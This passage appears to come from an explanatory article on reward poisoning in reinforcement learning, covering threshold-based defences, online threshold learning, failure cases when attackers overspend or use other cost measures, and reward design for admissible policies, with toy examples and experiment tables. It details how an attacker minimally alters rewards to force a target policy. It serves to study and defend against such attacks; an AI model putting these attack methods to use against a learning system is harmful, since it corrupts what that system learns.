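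The defence has no effect if the threshold is below the attacker's margin, because the agent still adopts the target policy. If the threshold is too high, the agent distrusts unaltered rewards. For example, under the unaltered reward (0, 0, 1, 0), the expert's policy scores 0.25 more than always staying. An agent with a threshold of 0.3 suspects that someone altered the reward to promote the expert's policy, so it leaves A only a fifth of the time and scores 0.583 instead of 0.75.

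An attacker who knows the threshold can exceed it, but only by making a larger change to the reward. In the two rooms, with a threshold of 0.2, the smallest successful change has a Euclidean size just above 0.73, compared with 0.41 against an undefended agent.

*Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) studies an agent that learns its threshold over T rounds while the attacker adapts its margin. The agent observes its true score after each round, which puts it in a much better position than the agent in the original problem, which never sees its true score. With D candidate thresholds, its total shortfall from the best fixed threshold is at most of order √(TD ln D), and in the worst case any learner's shortfall grows at least as fast as √T. If the true rewards are drawn at random from a fixed distribution and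 the agent also sees the true reward and the attacker's strategy after each round, the shortfall can grow as slowly as log T against a fixed margin. An agent that ignores the altered reward and learns only from past rounds can have a shortfall proportional to T. In a simulation with nine states, such an agent had to choose among 512 policies, while the agent using thresholds chose among 20 and learned much faster.

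### When the attack isn't the one assumed

The guarantee holds only if the attacker uses the assumed cost measure and solves its problem exactly. The table gives the outcomes in the two rooms for an agent with a threshold of 0.3. The true reward is (0, 0, 1, 0) throughout.

| What happened | Reward received | Chance of leaving A / B | Guaranteed score | True score | True score without the defence |
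|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest reward, margin 0.05 | (0.4, −0.2, 0.8, 0) | 20% / 0% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Nearest reward, margin 0.25 | (0.7, −0.4, 0.8, −0.1) | 50% / 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Smallest total change, margin 0.05 | (0.6, 0, 1, 0) | 20% / 0% | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Attacker overspends | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| No attack | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 20% / 0% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

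In the third and fourth rows, the true reward isn't among the originals the agent considers, so the guarantee doesn't hold. The most harm occurs when the attacker changes the reward more than necessary, by 1 instead of about 0.41. The defended agent then does worse than an agent that took the altered reward as true. In the second row, the attack is exactly as assumed and the guarantee holds, yet the agent still does worse than the target policy. This is possible because the guarantee is only a lower bound on the agent's score, and a large margin can make that bound very low.

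An agent that knows the attacker minimises the sum of absolute changes can use a similar convex program. If it knows only that the attacker uses some p-norm with finite p, finding the best worst-case policy is NP-hard. The crude rule of never taking the target's action still guarantees a minimum score. In the first row of the table, an agent following this rule moves in both rooms and has a guaranteed score of −0.1 and a true score of 0.

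If the attacker minimises the largest single change, the agent may have no guarantee. Suppose that, whatever policy it follows, the agent spends 90% of its time in a state where the attacker had no need to change the rewards. Once the attacker has made a large change elsewhere, it can change the rewards in this state by the same amount without increasing the largest change. The original rewards there could therefore have been lower or higher by that amount, and every policy has an unboundedly bad worst case.

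Prior information about the true reward can help the agent a great deal. The paper suggests using it but doesn't develop the idea. In the first row, the possible original rewards are (0.4 − 2t, −0.2 + t, 0.8 + t, 0). If the agent knows that true rewards lie between 0 and 1, t must be 0.2, so the original is exactly (0, 0, 1, 0). This works because the attacker ignored the range. An attacker who stayed within it would reveal less.

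### Experiments

Tests of the defence used small simulated environments in which every action failed 10% of the time. On a line of four states, with an attack margin of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.2, the optimal policy scored 0.34 under the true reward, the target policy −0.42 and the defended policy 0.03. The defence therefore recovered about 60% of the score lost under the target policy.

Two other experiments used a navigation task with nine states and a grid with 18 states. In the navigation task, the target policy scored −0.26 and the optimal policy scored 0.45. In the grid, the target policy scored −1.75 and the optimal policy scored −0.70. In both, the defended agent did much better than the target policy whenever the agent's threshold was at least the attacker's margin.

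Random noise in the rewards weakened the defence, more so when the researchers added it after the attack. The defence finds suspect neighbours by looking for leads that exactly match, and noise breaks those matches. Accepting leads within 0.1 of each other instead of 0.0001 helped with noisy rewards but lowered the score when there was no noise. Computing the defence for 100 states took 1.8 seconds on a laptop. The attacker always minimised the cost measure that the defender assumed, so these experiments give little evidence about attackers who change the rewards more than necessary or minimise something else.

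### Changing the reward in advance

A designer who controls the reward can act before the agent trains. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, suppose that the designer has a list of admissible actions for each state. A policy is admissible if it takes only those actions in the states it visits. The designer looks for a cheap change to the original reward r̄ after which every deterministic policy scoring within ε of the best is admissible:

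$$\min_{r}\ \max_{\pi}\ \lVert r-\bar r\rVert_2 - \lambda\,(\bar r\cdot d_\pi)$$

The maximum is over the near-optimal policies under r, so the designer plans for the agent picking the worst of them. λ is the weight the designer puts on performance under the original reward.

The designer's problem is much harder than the attacker's. The attacker has one target policy, while the designer has to find a low-cost policy to promote among all the admissible ones, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of states. Banihashem and colleagues prove that even with λ = 0, it is NP-hard to approximate the lowest cost to within a factor just under √(|S||A|), where |S||A| is the number of state-action pairs. The square root is 20 for 400 pairs.

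In a simpler version of the problem, the designer picks one admissible policy and changes the rewards so that it beats all others by ε. This adds at most (ε/μ_min)√(|S||A|) to the optimal objective, where μ_min is the smallest share of time that any policy spends in a state it visits. If actions don't affect transitions, the solution is exact and easy to compute. In each state, the designer raises the reward of the best admissible action and lowers the reward of every action that had a higher one to a common level. If two inadmissible actions have rewards of 10 and 9, an admissible one has a reward of 3, and the required lead is 1, the new rewards are 7, 7 and 8, the same numbers as in the attack on seven actions.

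For other environments they bound the designer's total loss Φ, meaning the size of the reward change plus λ times the fall in performance:

$$\Big(\lambda+\tfrac{1-\gamma}{2}\Big)\Delta \ \le\ \Phi\ \le\ \Big(\lambda+\tfrac{1}{\mu_{\min}}\Big)\Delta+\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\min}}\sqrt{|S||A|}$$

Here Δ is the difference in score between the best policy and the best admissible one. Suppose the door out of A is unsafe, so the designer bans leaving A. Then Δ is 0.25, and with λ = 1 and a very small ε the bounds are 0.31 and 1.25. The designer's best option is to promote staying put in each room, for a total of 0.41 + 0.25 = 0.66. A second pair of bounds, based on gaps in action values, is 0.25 and 1.21.

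The designer has now made the same change an attacker would make. An agent running the defence described above would treat the change as tampering and use the unsafe door a fifth of the time. A designer who relies on small reward changes therefore needs to confirm them to the agent in a way an attacker can't forge.

For larger problems, the researchers propose a local search. It starts from the best admissible policy, bans one of that policy's actions, finds the best policy that remains and keeps it if the total improves. They compared it with promoting the best admissible policy and with a greedy method based on action values (lower is better):

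| Environment | Best admissible policy | Greedy method | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path beside a cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Actions that someone may hack | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass the agent should avoid | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

The search can't do worse than its starting point, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best solution. In the second environment, it steered the agent to a goal worth 5 instead of an admissible one worth 10, because promoting the first took a smaller change to the reward. A designer who cares more about the task than about the size of the change should set λ higher.

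### Cheap changes and wide gaps

The simpler measure is to widen the gap between good and bad actions, for example by paying 1 for every wanted action and 0 for the rest. Suppose the designer of the two rooms wants the expert's policy, bans staying in A and asks for a lead of 0.5. The cheapest reward that achieves this is (−1/3, 1/6, 7/6, 0). The simple reward, (0, 1, 1, 0), gives the same lead over always staying. The last three columns show how much an attacker must be able to change each entry to induce each unwanted policy:

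| Reward | Distance from the true reward | Stay in both | Move in both | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| (−1/3, 1/6, 7/6, 0) | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The simple reward makes moving in both rooms easier to induce than before. Changes below ½ can be enough, contrary to the earlier guarantee for such rewards, because an agent may accept a low reward for leaving B to collect a raised one for leaving A. The optimised reward makes all three policies at least as hard to induce, and it changes less.

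To use the optimised reward, the designer must know the transition probabilities, and the system must accept rewards outside the range 0 to 1. Here, that means switching off a range check that would block some attacks. The reward is easy to calculate when the designer wants one particular policy in a small environment, and the local search can handle a list of admissible actions. Giving a reward of 1 for right actions and 0 for others is practical when the designer knows which actions are right but not where they lead, as long as someone then checks which unwanted policies have become easier to induce. Worst-case planning is worth using only when the designer can no longer correct the agent's reward and there is good reason to expect an attacker who minimises a known cost.
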